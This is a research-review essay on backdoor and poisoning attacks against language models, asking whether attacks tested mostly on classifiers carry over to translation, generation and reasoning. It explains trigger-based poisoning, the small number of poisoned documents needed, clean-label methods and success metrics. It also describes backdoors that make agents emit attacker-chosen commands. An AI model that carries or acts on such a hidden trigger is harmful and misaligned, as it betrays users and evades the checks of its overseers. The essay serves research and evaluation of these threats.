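# Backdoor attacks tested only on classification, and what is known about generation, translation and reasoning

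## How a backdoor attack works and how it is tested on a classifier

A backdoor attack alters a machine-learning model so that it behaves normally on ordinary inputs but produces output chosen by the attacker when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The earliest demonstrations, in 2017, used images. In one, a road-sign model with a backdoor classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the attacker's mark was on it. Attacks on text models followed within two years, and most of the early ones targeted classifiers, which pick one label from a short fixed list. Language models are now used mostly to write, translate and reason, and an attack's success rate on a classifier does not establish how well the same attack would work on those tasks.

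An attacker can also poison training data to ruin a model, which the US standards institute NIST (2025) classes as availability poisoning. This degrades the model on all inputs, so routine accuracy checks usually reveal it, whereas they do not reveal a backdoor. A backdoor also differs from an adversarial example, which is an input crafted to fool a model whose training nobody tampered with. It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a model has a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors, describes plain misclassification as a major source of false alarms, because a model that keeps getting one category wrong may have a backdoor or may just be badly trained.

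### A film-review classifier with a backdoor

Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, attacked a model that labels film reviews positive or negative. Their attacker can add examples to the training data but does not control the training process or the finished model. He chooses a bland sentence about having seen the film, inserts it at random places in some negative reviews, and changes their labels to positive. The developer, unaware of the tampering, trains the model on this data. The model learns to tell praise from complaint, but it also learns from the altered reviews to label any review containing the sentence as positive. The attacker can then add the sentence to a negative review to get it labelled positive.

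The sentence is the trigger, "positive" is the target label, and the classifier is the victim model. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. Dai and Chen trained on 10,000 reviews, so altering 100 of them gave a poisoning rate of 1%. At that rate, a 15-word trigger sentence made the classifier label about 95% of the negative test reviews as positive, and a five-word sentence about 82%. At 2%, every trigger length they tried succeeded on more than 96%. Accuracy on ordinary reviews hardly changed. The victim model with the 15-word trigger at 1% scored 84.4%, and a model trained on clean data scored 84.5%.

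The attacked model was an LSTM, a small recurrent network of a type that predates today's language models, so the figures are out of date, but the basic method still works. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the web text from which a 4-billion-parameter model first learned language, and the backdoor remained after all the later clean training.

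Besides sentences, attackers have used rare words, a fixed grammatical structure, and imitations of biblical or poetic style as triggers. A grammar or style trigger leaves no odd word for a filter to catch, but the attacker has to rewrite the whole review to apply it, which complicates scoring.

The poisoning rate is less informative for large models than it seems. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make any of the models write gibberish when the trigger appeared, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The outcome depended on the number of poisoned documents, while the percentage mostly reflected how much clean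 text surrounded them.

In Dai and Chen's attack, anyone reading through the training data might notice a scathing review labelled "positive". A clean-label attack avoids this by putting the trigger only into reviews that are already positive, so every poisoned example keeps its correct label. It also suits an attacker who can submit examples but cannot control how others label them, a situation that NIST considers realistic. However, clean-label attacks are less efficient. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) explains that the words of a positive review already account for its label, so the model is less likely to learn to connect the label with the trigger. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) reports an experiment on SST-2, a standard collection of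 sentences from film reviews. An attack that changed labels reached 100% success with fewer than 300 poisoned examples, while a straightforward clean-label attack needed close to 3,000.

### The training objective

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, write the attacker's goal as a single minimisation:

$$\theta_P=\arg\min_{\theta}\left[\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in D_c}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)+\sum_{(x_j^*,\,y_t)\in D_p}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_j^*;\theta),\,y_t\big)\right]$$

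The symbol $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $\theta_P$ denotes their values once the backdoor is in place. The model's output for the input $x$ is $f(x;\theta)$. The clean part of the training data, $D_c$, contains reviews $x_i$ with their correct labels $y_i$. In the poisoned part, $D_p$, each $x_j^*$ is a review $x_j$ with the trigger $\tau$ added, which Cheng and colleagues write as $x_j^*=x_j\oplus\tau$. The target label $y_t$ is "positive" here. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a penalty that grows as the model's output moves further from the label paired with the input, and "arg min" means the parameter values that minimize the total penalty.

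The sum over $D_c$ keeps the model accurate on ordinary reviews. The sum over $D_p$ becomes small only if the model labels triggered reviews positive. One model can satisfy both because the trigger rarely appears in the clean data. Clean-label attacks are harder because $x_j$ is already a positive review, so a competent model gives it the label $y_t$ and the second sum is small before the model has learned anything about the trigger.

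If an attacker only contributes data, the developer performs this minimisation by training as usual on $D_c$ and $D_p$ together. Mathematically, $y_t$ does not have to be a label. It could be a sentence or a paragraph, so in principle the same objective covers an attack on a translator or a chatbot.

### Where the attack enters

*A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by how much of the model has to change.

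In full training or fine-tuning, every parameter in $\theta$ can change. The poisoned data may be in the large body of text used for pretraining or in the smaller dataset used for fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a general model to a task. A downloaded model may also already contain a backdoor. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) altered the parameters of a pretrained model so that the backdoor remained after fine-tuning on clean film reviews.

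Changing every parameter of a large model takes a lot of computation, so developers often freeze $\theta$ and train a small add-on with parameters $\phi$. The attacker then minimises the same objective over $\phi$ alone. The popular method LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, to a frozen matrix $W$, so the model uses $W+AB$ in place of $W$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers; with an inner dimension of 8, $A$ and $B$ hold 65,536 between them. Another kind of add-on is a learned prompt, a short sequence of trained vectors that the system places before every input. With either kind, the backdoor can be in the add-on while the original model stays clean.

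An attack through the prompt alone involves no training, so the objective above does not apply. A prompt often contains an instruction, a few demonstrations (worked examples that show the model how to do the task) and then the question. An attacker who controls the prompt alters some of the demonstrations, and the model picks up the meaning of the trigger from them. BadChain, an attack on models that reason step by step, works this way. Here "poisoning rate" means the share of demonstrations that the attacker has altered. Two altered demonstrations out of eight make a rate of 25%, which can't usefully be compared with a rate of 1% in a training set.

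Reese and colleagues list a rarer route as well, in which the attacker builds the backdoor into the architecture of the network.

### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Two numbers describe an attack on a classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the victim model labels correctly. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test inputs to which it gives the target label. In the symbols already introduced, Kirci and Gursoy's definitions are:

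$$\text{Clean accuracy}=\frac{\text{number of }(x,y)\in T\text{ with }f(x;\theta_P)=y}{\text{number of }(x,y)\in T}$$

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\text{number of }(x,y)\in T'\text{ with }f(x\oplus\tau;\theta_P)=y_t}{\text{number of }(x,y)\in T'}$$

$T$ is the whole test set, and $T'$ contains the test inputs whose true label is not the target. For the film-review classifier, $T'$ is the negative reviews.

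In an invented example, a tester adds the trigger to 1,000 negative reviews and runs them through the victim model, which labels 960 of them positive, an ASR of 96%. An unattacked model with the same design but clean training data labels 60 of the same triggered reviews positive, and these are ordinary mistakes. The backdoor therefore accounts for a rise of 90 percentage points, from 6% to 96%. The victim model mislabels between 900 and 940 reviews that the unattacked model labels correctly.

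If the unattacked model had instead labelled 800 of the triggered reviews positive, the victim model's ASR would still be 96%, but the attack would have added only 16 points. We therefore can't distinguish the two cases from the ASR alone.

The choice of test inputs can also inflate the attack success rate (ASR). Suppose the tester also adds the trigger to 1,000 positive reviews, and the unattacked model correctly labels 940 of them positive. Counted over all 2,000 reviews, a model with no backdoor then has an ASR of 50%. This is why Kirci and Gursoy restrict $T'$. Kurita and colleagues impose the same restriction but call the measure the label flip rate. Zhao and colleagues define ASR over "the poisoned test dataset" without mentioning this restriction, so a reader has to check how each study built its test set.

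Real baselines vary widely. With rare words as triggers, Kurita and colleagues measured 4.2% on an unattacked sentiment model. Dai and Chen reported no such figure for their clean model, but it misclassified 15.5% of all test reviews. If the errors fell evenly on both classes, the model would have labelled roughly that share of negative reviews as positive without any attack, which is still far below a result of 95%.

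For style triggers the problem is serious. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, gave triggered test sentences to models that had never seen poisoned data. On SST-2, with the trigger in the form of poetic style, an unattacked BERT (a widely used language model from 2018) already gave the target label 79% of the time. The poisoned BERT reached 93%, so the backdoor had added about 14 points. On a hate-speech dataset the same style trigger added less than two. Grammar triggers held up much better: on SST-2 the unattacked BERT stood at 25% and the poisoned one at 98%. Shen and colleagues trace the high baselines partly to the rewriting, which produces strange text that a classifier easily misreads, and which sometimes changes the sentiment itself, so that the "wrong" label is in fact right. They propose reporting the difference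 between the two models:

$$\text{ASRD}=\left|\,\text{ASR}(\text{poisoned model})-\text{ASR}(\text{unattacked model})\,\right|$$

Both rates must come from the same triggered test set. The measure has not replaced plain ASR, but any study can run the control behind it with little effort. Hu and colleagues did so in 2026 with language models that operate a computer's command line. Their clean models never produced the attacker's command, with or without the trigger. Their headline ASR of 92.7% counts a prompt as a success if the command appears in at least one of 32 attempts, so it is not directly comparable to a classifier's 96%, which is based on one answer per input.

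### Labels, translations, texts and chains of reasoning

Classification differs from other tasks in how simple the output is to check. For a film review, the model returns "positive" or "negative", and a tester only needs to compare one word with another.

In translation, the model might turn the review into German. A correct translation has to keep the review's meaning, but it can be worded in several ways. The output is a whole text, and the attacker may care about only one phrase in it. Cheng and colleagues describe the attacker's aim as getting malicious content into the translation. The rest of the sentence can be good German.

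Open-ended generation, such as summarising the review or answering an instruction about it, gives the model even more freedom, since many different texts are acceptable. The attacker's aim can also be open-ended. Reese and colleagues' programme built one set of models in which the trigger made the model answer the question correctly and then move on to an advertisement for an invented product. The advertisements often suited the user's question and went beyond those in the training data, so a search for one fixed string would have missed them. The evaluator has to decide what counts as a successful attack, and scoring free text is harder than matching a label.

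A simple rule is sometimes enough to judge whether an attack succeeded. Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German when the trigger appears, and their attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered outputs that switch languages. They also tested strings that resembled the trigger, to check that these did not activate the backdoor.

In multi-step reasoning, a model may write a long text before it gives a short answer. For example, a model asked for a film's average score across five reviews may write out the addition and division before it gives the number. These written steps are called its chain-of-thought, and an attacker can interfere with them as well as with the answer. The number is as easy to check as a label, but it does not come from a fixed list. A model would therefore almost never produce a particular wrong average by chance, whereas random guessing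 between two labels produces the attacker's target half the time.

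## What literature reviews say about the tasks tested

Several reviews describe classification as the usual test for backdoor attacks. The broadest claim comes from Das, Amini and Wu (2024), whose *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* surveys attacks on language models and defences against them. They write that "the majority of backdoor attack methods focus on simple learning tasks", give classification as their example of a simple task, and name the attacks BadPrompt, ProAttack, LLMBkd and BadChain. They add that the performance of "these methods" on other learning and reasoning tasks, such as generation and translation, "has not been evaluated yet".

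That wording appears in the November 2024 revision of the preprint. *ACM Computing Surveys* published the final article, Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in June 2025. Das, Amini and Wu's university marks it as a most-cited paper in ESI, a citation database, so the survey has been widely read.

### BadChain in the survey's text and table

BadPrompt attacks models that rely on a learned prompt. ProAttack is a clean-label attack that uses the prompt itself as the trigger. LLMBkd, also clean-label, uses a language model to rewrite the poisoned examples in a particular style. BadChain alters the demonstrations in the prompt.

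Das and colleagues also summarise each attack in a table with a column for limitations, which supports the text for three attacks. They note that BadPrompt and ProAttack cover only classification, and that LLMBkd covers a few tasks, such as classification and sentiment analysis. Sentiment analysis, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, is a form of classification, and the title of the LLMBkd paper describes the attack's targets as text classifiers.

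The text lists BadChain among attacks that focus on classification, but the table describes it as an attack on reasoning tasks. According to the table, BadChain inserts the backdoor among the model's reasoning steps, which changes the final output. The last column gives the limitation that BadChain might do worse on reasoning tasks other than the two in its own paper. The table is right, because BadChain's known results are all on reasoning.

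Part of the sentence may still hold for BadChain. According to the sentence, each attack focuses on simple tasks, and nobody has measured it on generation or translation. The first claim is false for BadChain. The second fits the table's entries on translation. Whether it holds for generation depends on what counts as generation, because a model that writes out its reasoning is generating text, but the tester usually scores only the short final answer.

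### Attacks that did reach translation and generation

"These methods" could mean either the four named attacks or the majority of backdoor attacks, the subject of the previous sentence. A reader who assumes the second meaning and forgets the word "majority" will conclude that nobody had tried backdoor attacks on generation or translation by late 2024.

Researchers had already tested backdoor attacks on translation and summarization by 2021. *BadNL* (2020) covers attacks on sentiment classifiers and neural machine translation systems. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 case in which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained models to insert propaganda or a chosen opinion into their summaries and translations.

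The survey by Das and colleagues also contains counterexamples, attacks meant to do something other than produce a wrong label, and some of them are on the same pages as the disputed sentence. Two target models that analyse and write computer code. Another makes a fine-tuned model reveal private data, such as addresses and patient numbers, when the trigger appears. Das and colleagues also report that BadAgent, which targets language models that carry out tasks as agents, was tested on three agent tasks.

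BadPrompt, ProAttack and LLMBkd appear to have been tested only on classifiers. This is not true of backdoor attacks in general, because several published attacks target translation systems.

Whether "majority" is accurate depends on what counts as a backdoor attack. The table lists seven attacks under that heading and describes four, a narrow majority, as confined to classification or similar tasks: BadPrompt, ProAttack, LLMBkd and BadGPT (an attack on a model fine-tuned by reinforcement learning). Das and colleagues list seven more attacks under a separate heading, data poisoning. Three of those target models that complete or suggest code, one targets image generators, and one biases a model's answers to ordinary instructions. The table describes none of the seven as limited to classification, yet several use triggers and so would belong in the count under the definition of a backdoor attack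 used so far. Across all fourteen rows, four attacks are confined to classification or similar tasks.

The table's examples are not a representative sample of the literature, so neither four in seven nor four in fourteen is an estimate for the whole field. The two figures do show how easily a reviewer can change the proportion by moving a heading.

### How other reviewers describe the balance

Earlier reviewers made this observation more cautiously than Das, Amini and Wu did in their survey. *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (2022) reports that most of the works it covers attack text classification, and that attacks on other tasks are underdeveloped. It does mention attacks on question answering and text generation, most of which insert a whole sentence as the trigger.

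*A Comprehensive Overview of Backdoor Attacks in Large Language Models* (2023) names 23 datasets used in attacks on text classification, including film reviews, spam and news topics. It notes that there have been fewer investigations of machine translation, question answering, summarisation and some other common uses of language models, which is a defensible description. Das and colleagues cite this overview and adopt its division of attacks by where the trigger enters: the input, the prompt, the instruction or the demonstrations. Their stronger wording, "has not been evaluated yet", is not defensible if it refers to the field, but it may be a careless shortening of the overview's point.

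Cheng and colleagues agree that most work attacks text classification, but add that researchers have reported generation backdoors on a large scale in large language models. Their review also comes closest to giving a breakdown by task, with a table of datasets and the works that used them. It lists more than 50 attack works under sentiment analysis, 28 under toxic-language detection, 10 under question answering, 8 under translation and 5 under summarisation. The imbalance is large, but the eight translation works are enough to show that backdoor attacks have not been tested only on classification.

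These figures are hard to turn into shares of the literature because a work appears once for every task it covers. At least four of the eight translation works also appear under a classification task. Two works appear under both translation and summarisation, so those two rows together cover eleven different works. Cheng and colleagues also say that their list of datasets is not exhaustive.

Zhao and colleagues make a more limited claim, that backdoor research on parameter-efficient fine-tuning (training small add-ons such as LoRA) mainly concerns classification. There could still be many generation experiments with other methods, such as full fine-tuning, so the claim doesn't extend to backdoor attacks as a whole.

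Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* that many defences applied to the training data or the model before deployment have been shown to work only on "simpler text classification tasks", and that text generation is yet to be explored. This is evidence of a gap in defence research. It does not imply that attacks have been limited to classifiers, and the survey also describes an attack on models that turn one text into another.

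"Yet to be explored" is a little too strong even for defences. Zhou and colleagues themselves describe a defence designed for translation and dialogue systems, and another, CleanGen, which replaces suspicious words in a model's output as the model generates it. They seem to have made a false claim about all studies of defences from something true of many, as Das, Amini and Wu did with attacks.

Their list of datasets suggests that the balance has shifted away from classification. Five of the ten datasets they describe as commonly used in work on backdoor attacks are for labelling texts, such as film reviews or hateful messages. The other five consist of conversations, instructions or questions on forbidden topics, to which a model has to write a reply. The 2023 overview placed almost all of the field's activity in classification. The comparison is rough because the two lists come from different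 reviewers with different purposes, but it fits the remark by Cheng and colleagues about large language models.

### The one systematic review

None of these reviewers explains how they chose papers in enough detail for someone else to repeat the selection. In a systematic review, the reviewers set search terms and inclusion criteria first, then include every paper that meets them. Fendley and colleagues did a systematic review of poisoning attacks on language models. They searched the Semantic Scholar database for papers from 2018 onwards whose title or abstract contained terms for poisoning, language models and training. They screened the results by hand, which left 65 papers, and recorded 34 traits of each.

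One of those traits was the task the attacked model was originally trained for. Fendley and colleagues should therefore have been able to count how many papers tested classification and how many tested generation, but they did not publish a count. They write only that "many" of the papers demonstrate poisoning on sentiment analysis and classification, which could be fewer than half.

They do publish counts for other features:

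| Feature that a paper addresses | Papers, out of 65 |
|---|---|
| Hiding the attack in the input or the model | 39 |
| Surviving defences | 35 |
| Efficiency, meaning how little data the attacker must alter | 28 |
| Using a concept, such as a writing style or a political slant, in place of a fixed string | 27 |
| "Unique tasks" | 26 |
| Surviving further training | 23 |
| Carrying over to new tasks | 20 |
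| Clean labels | 15 |

The review puts 26 of its 65 papers (40%) under "unique tasks", but this figure doesn't measure how many went beyond classification. The category covers code generation, toxic chatbots, image generation and questions about pictures, but it also includes attacks on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training, and three papers that use backdoors for protective purposes such as removing personal information. The review discusses some attacks on summaries, translations and chatbot answers under concepts instead. The categories also overlap heavily. The eight counts add up to 213, so the average paper falls into more than three of them.

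The inclusion criteria matter just as much. Fendley and colleagues excluded attacks that work through the prompt alone, such as BadChain, and attacks on agent systems rather than the underlying model. Both exclusions remove work that has little to do with classification. Of the four attacks in the disputed sentence, only LLMBkd appears in their references. Different but equally careful criteria could have produced a noticeably different mix of tasks.

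Counting by task would also require a clear definition of "task". Das and colleagues describe an attack on general-purpose language models with between 1.3 billion and 6 billion parameters. Its designers wanted the backdoor to work however a user worded the request, which they regarded as much harder than attacking a classifier with a fixed set of abilities, but they tested it on four text classification tasks. The attack would therefore count as classification in a tally by type of test, which is the relevant one here, even though a tally by type of model would put it under generation.

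The claim that most backdoor attacks have been tested on classification therefore rests on the reviewers' reading of the literature. It is probably right for the period they cover, since at least three groups of reviewers reached it and the lists in Cheng and colleagues' review strongly support it. But the reviews give no reliable percentage, and the claim is becoming outdated. Souly and colleagues' experiments with gibberish and language switching (2025) and Hu and colleagues' attack on command-line agents (2026) are too recent for these reviews, and neither attack was on a classifier.

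### From missing tests to predictions

A review can establish which experiments researchers have published, but not how an experiment nobody ran would have turned out. For example, LLMBkd has no reported result on translation. The attack might work well on a translator, or it might fail. Because a translator has no target label, the attack might also need so much redesign that it would no longer be the same attack.

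The survey by Das and colleagues contains a few predictions of this kind, including that BadChain might do worse on other reasoning tasks and that attacks which succeed on older and smaller models may be ineffective on large ones. Both are reasonable guesses and are worded as guesses, but a list of the tasks an attack has been tested on doesn't support either.

Literature reviews may also undercount the tasks on which attacks have been tested. If a team tries an attack on summarization and it fails, the team may well leave that experiment out of the paper, and a reviewer will record the attack as untested on that task. The missing results would therefore be disproportionately failures. Nobody has measured how often failed backdoor experiments go unreported.

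Experiments that test one attack on different tasks are more informative. The closest examples in the systematic review are the 20 papers in its row on new tasks, although the new task can be another kind of classification. Fendley and colleagues cite two studies, from 2023 and 2024, in which poisoned instruction data produced backdoors that transferred across different types of task. At least some attacks that use instruction data can therefore transfer, but BadPrompt hides its backdoor in a learned prompt and would need to be tested separately.

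## Why classification became the usual test

Researchers who test backdoor attacks only on classification seldom explain why. Most of the stated reasons come from reviewers, who usually present them as guesses. Some suggest that a model links a trigger to a label more easily than to a generated text. Others point to the work of making poisoned examples, the lack of agreed scores for generated text, or the field's existing benchmark tasks. Clean-label attacks, which suit classification unusually well, probably contributed too, although the reviewers don't name them as a cause.

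### Linking a trigger to a label or to a text

Zhao and colleagues write that translation and question answering are harder to attack than classification, perhaps because of the "greater uncertainty in the labels". A sentence has many possible translations, far more than the two labels a film review can be given. Zhao and colleagues also expect classification to become harder to attack as the set of labels becomes more complex, especially if the attacker can't train the model. Cheng and colleagues similarly suggest that a model may learn a false link between trigger and target more easily when the target is a label. Neither group supports its suggestion with an experiment.

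The argument conflates the number of outputs a model could produce with the number the attacker wants. An attacker who wants the same sentence every time has only one target, just like an attacker who wants the label "positive". Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation*, use much the same training objective as Cheng and colleagues, but pair each poisoned input $x'$ with a malicious output $y'$, which can be the same for every input or different for each.

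A language model writes one word at a time (more exactly, one word or word fragment), so the probability $p(y'\mid x')$ that it writes $y'$ after reading $x'$ is a product over the words $w_1,\dots,w_m$ of $y'$. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

$$\log p(y'\mid x')=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\log p(w_k\mid w_1,\dots,w_{k-1},x')$$

Suppose $y'$ is always the same four-word sentence. The trigger then mainly has to change the first word, because the poisoned examples contain only one continuation and the other three words should follow almost automatically. A fixed sentence should therefore be about as easy to learn as a label, regardless of how many other sentences the model could have written.

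A plausible but wrong translation is a different kind of target because it depends on the input. The model has to translate each new sentence while making the kind of error the attacker chose, so it can't just memorise a single continuation.

Sun and colleagues tested both kinds of target, on small models that are now history. Their translation models, from English to German, had one malicious output, four words long, for every triggered sentence. Their dialogue models had 134,436 different ones, all offensive replies taken from film and television subtitles. They scored the outputs with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how far a text overlaps with a reference text. For the attack scores, the reference was the malicious output. With a rare word as the trigger, the results were as follows:

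| Poisoned examples per clean example | Attack BLEU, translation (153,000 clean pairs) | Attack BLEU, translation (3.9 million clean pairs) | Attack BLEU, dialogue | Clean BLEU, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.86 |
| 0.01 | 90.19 | 97.1 | 0.27 | 1.82 |
| 0.05 | 98.76 | 99.2 | 1.58 | 1.52 |
| 0.1 | 99.12 | 99.5 | 2.65 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 99.9 | 4.13 | 1.25 |

The translation models learned the fixed sentence almost perfectly from one poisoned example per hundred clean ones, and their scores on ordinary translation hardly fell (28.74 against 28.78 on the smaller dataset). So a large output space does not by itself protect a model. That ratio still meant about 1,500 poisoned examples for the smaller dataset and 39,000 for the larger, and Sun and colleagues did not look for the smallest number that would work.

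The low scores in the dialogue column don't establish that the attack failed. The clean dialogue model scored only 1.86 on ordinary conversation, because a remark has many acceptable replies and a good one may share no words with the reference. A backdoored model could likewise answer every triggered remark with a new insult and still score close to zero. At the highest ratio, the triggered replies scored better than the ordinary ones, 4.13 against 1.25. The two tasks also differ in data and text length, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of fixed versus input-dependent targets.

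In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of poisoned output in the same set-up. They poisoned models trained to follow instructions on hundreds of tasks and tested them on 119 unseen tasks. Every poisoned output was the trigger phrase itself in one version and a randomly drawn word in the other. The fixed output lowered the models' scores on triggered inputs by 39.3 points on average, and the random words by 20.0.

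A consistent target therefore did about twice the damage. But a random word has no connection with the input, so the experiment does not measure how hard it is to learn a plausible wrong answer. The models did not learn the fixed target properly either. Many of them gave a single character or nothing where they had been trained to give the trigger phrase, and their average output was 2 characters long, compared with about 27 for an unpoisoned model. The attack broke the models but largely failed to make them repeat the phrase.

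Results on question answering also suggest that models can learn fixed targets. *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* tabulates two backdoor attacks on a standard question-answering dataset, with success rates between 88% and 99% depending on the model. The attacks on film-review sentences in the same table reached 93% to 100%. But the survey notes that most attacks on question answering use one answer for every poisoned question, and that users may become suspicious when unrelated questions get the same reply. A classifier can return "positive" many times a day without raising such suspicion. Someone attacking a text-producing model therefore has a reason to prefer an input-dependent target, even though it is harder to build.

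The same survey gives this extra work as a likely reason for the imbalance. To poison a classifier, an attacker adds the trigger and changes a label. For other tasks, the attacker has to devise a suitable wrong output for each example. This was an obstacle in 2022, but it is much smaller now because a language model can write the outputs. In *AutoBackdoor* (2025), a language-model agent produces both the trigger and a natural-looking response to suit each instruction.

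Cheng and colleagues themselves raise a counterpoint to the label-space argument, suggesting that large models may be vulnerable because they follow instructions and have so many parameters. The point about instructions is plausible, since a model that can already write a hostile summary on request only has to learn from the poisoned data when to write one. Fendley and colleagues describe two attacks that fit this account. In one, the trigger made a model respond as though the user's request included an extra instruction from the attacker. In the other, between 100 and 500 politically slanted answers were enough to bias a model's answers even on topics outside the training examples. In both attacks, the target output depended on the input.

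The evidence on model size is mixed. When Wan and colleagues made triggered texts look positive to a classifier, a model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many errors as one with 770 million. But when they tried to break arbitrary tasks, the 770-million model's scores fell by 36.9 points, compared with 25.0 for a model with 11 billion. Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found in *The 'Sure' Trap* that a backdoor needed about as many poisoned examples in a model with 1 billion parameters as in one with 8 billion. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant across model sizes.

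### Clean-label attacks and the shared correct answer

In the clean-label version of the film-review attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to reviews that are already positive, and the model learns to associate the trigger with praise. Recent definitions, such as those in *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) and *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), still refer to a target label or class.

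The attacker needs a large set $S(y_t)$ of training inputs whose correct output is the target $y_t$, so that he can poison them, and he needs inputs outside that set to attack later. In a hypothetical dataset of 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative reviews, $S(\text{positive})$ contains the 5,000 positive reviews, and negative reviews are the kind he wants to attack. If the task is translation from German and the target is a particular English sentence, $S(y_t)$ contains only the few German sentences with that meaning.

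Question answering has the same problem. If the attacker adds the trigger to a question about the capital of France and another about the boiling point of water, and leaves both answers correct, the answers share nothing that the model could link to the trigger. Mathematics is harder still for the attacker, who wants wrong solutions, because every correctly solved problem with a trigger in it trains the model to solve problems correctly.

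There are ways around this, but they change the attack. An attacker could collect only questions whose correct answer is "Paris", or only sums that come to 12. The shared answer would then act as a label, making this in effect a classification attack. The attacker could instead choose examples whose correct answers share a property, such as being curt or being in French. A trigger could in principle teach a model that manner of answering from correct examples alone. It is much harder to see how correct examples could teach it to make a particular mistake.

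Even on classifiers, correct labels make the attack weaker. Wan and colleagues explain why with a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word or phrase. Let $s$ be the total score of a text, with high scores meaning positive, let $x_T$ be the number of times the trigger appears in it, and let $w_T$ be the trigger's weight. For a text labelled positive, the training signal on that weight is

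$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_T}=-\frac{x_T}{1+e^{s}}$$

For a text that contains the trigger once, the signal is about 0.05 if the classifier already considers the text clearly positive ($s=3$), and about 0.95, or twenty times as large, if it considers the text clearly negative ($s=-3$). An attacker who can change labels can use the negative texts, but a clean-label attacker is limited to texts that really are positive and does best with those that are barely positive. Kirci and Gursoy build on the same idea by poisoning examples that the model gets wrong or is unsure about.

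With 100 poisoned examples, Wan and colleagues' attack made the model misclassify 92.8% of triggered negative texts when they changed the labels, and 55.6% when they kept the labels correct (a clean-label attack). With 400 clean-label examples, the rate rose to 77.6%. Fendley and colleagues cite another attack that exceeded 90% success by altering 0.145% of the training data when it changed labels, but had to alter 1.5% when it kept them correct. When Wan and colleagues attacked arbitrary tasks, they deliberately made every poisoned output wrong.

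It is also unclear what "correct" means for free text. Fendley and colleagues propose to measure how clean an attack is by checking whether a human would give each poisoned example the same label. This works for film reviews, but two careful people will write different answers to an open question, so a mismatch is only weak evidence that an attack isn't clean. Fendley and colleagues also note that an attacker can change a few pixels without affecting what a picture shows, whereas inserting the word "no" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

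Clean-label attacks on generated text have been slow to appear. *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021) presented an attack that its designers called the first clean-label backdoor attack on text, and illustrated it with sentences from film reviews. Sun and colleagues then tried that attack on translation, still describing its poisoned samples as correctly labelled, and reported attack scores of 84 and 93 at the lowest poisoning ratio. But their translation data had only one malicious output, a four-word sentence that can't be the correct translation of many thousands of different sentences, so their version of the attack seems not to have been clean-label.

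Three years later, *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems* (2024) reported that attacks with changed labels had succeeded on translation and speech recognition, but that clean-label attacks on such tasks "have not received the same attention". The paper adapts a clean-label attack to systems that interpret spoken language.

The attempts from 2025 and 2026 to extend clean-label attacks to generation mostly loosen the definition of "clean-label". Tan and colleagues write that clean-label work has mainly concerned classification, and they call their approach "benign-label". Their attacker replaces the original output with a harmless one, so the data looks innocent but the label has changed. *Wolf Hidden in Sheep's Conversations* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a true clean-label attack on generation by poisoning chat models with only harmless questions and acceptable answers.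 *CBV* (2026) applies clean-label attacks to models that process pictures as well as text. It alters the pictures, which avoids the difficulty of changing a sentence without changing its meaning.

None of these provides a counterpart in translation or mathematics to the film-review attack, meaning an attack in which correct examples teach a model to give a chosen wrong answer. Researchers who wanted to study clean-label attacks therefore had good reason to choose a classifier. It is an inference that this reason guided their choices, and it could explain only part of the imbalance, because only 15 of the 65 papers in Fendley and colleagues' review address clean labels.

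### Scoring generated text

Fendley and colleagues write the attack success rate (ASR) in a form that suits any task:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F\big(y_i,\,M(x_i^*)\big)$$

$M(x_i^*)$ is the victim model's output for the $i$-th of $N$ triggered inputs, and $y_i$ is the correct output. The success function $F$ scores each output from 0 (failure) to 1 (success). On a classifier, $F$ is 1 if the output is the target label and 0 otherwise. For generated text, the researcher has to choose $F$, and that choice can affect the measured success rate more than the attack does. Some studies use a fractional score, such as a toxicity rating. An average of 0.5 could then mean that half the outputs are extremely toxic or that all of them are moderately toxic.

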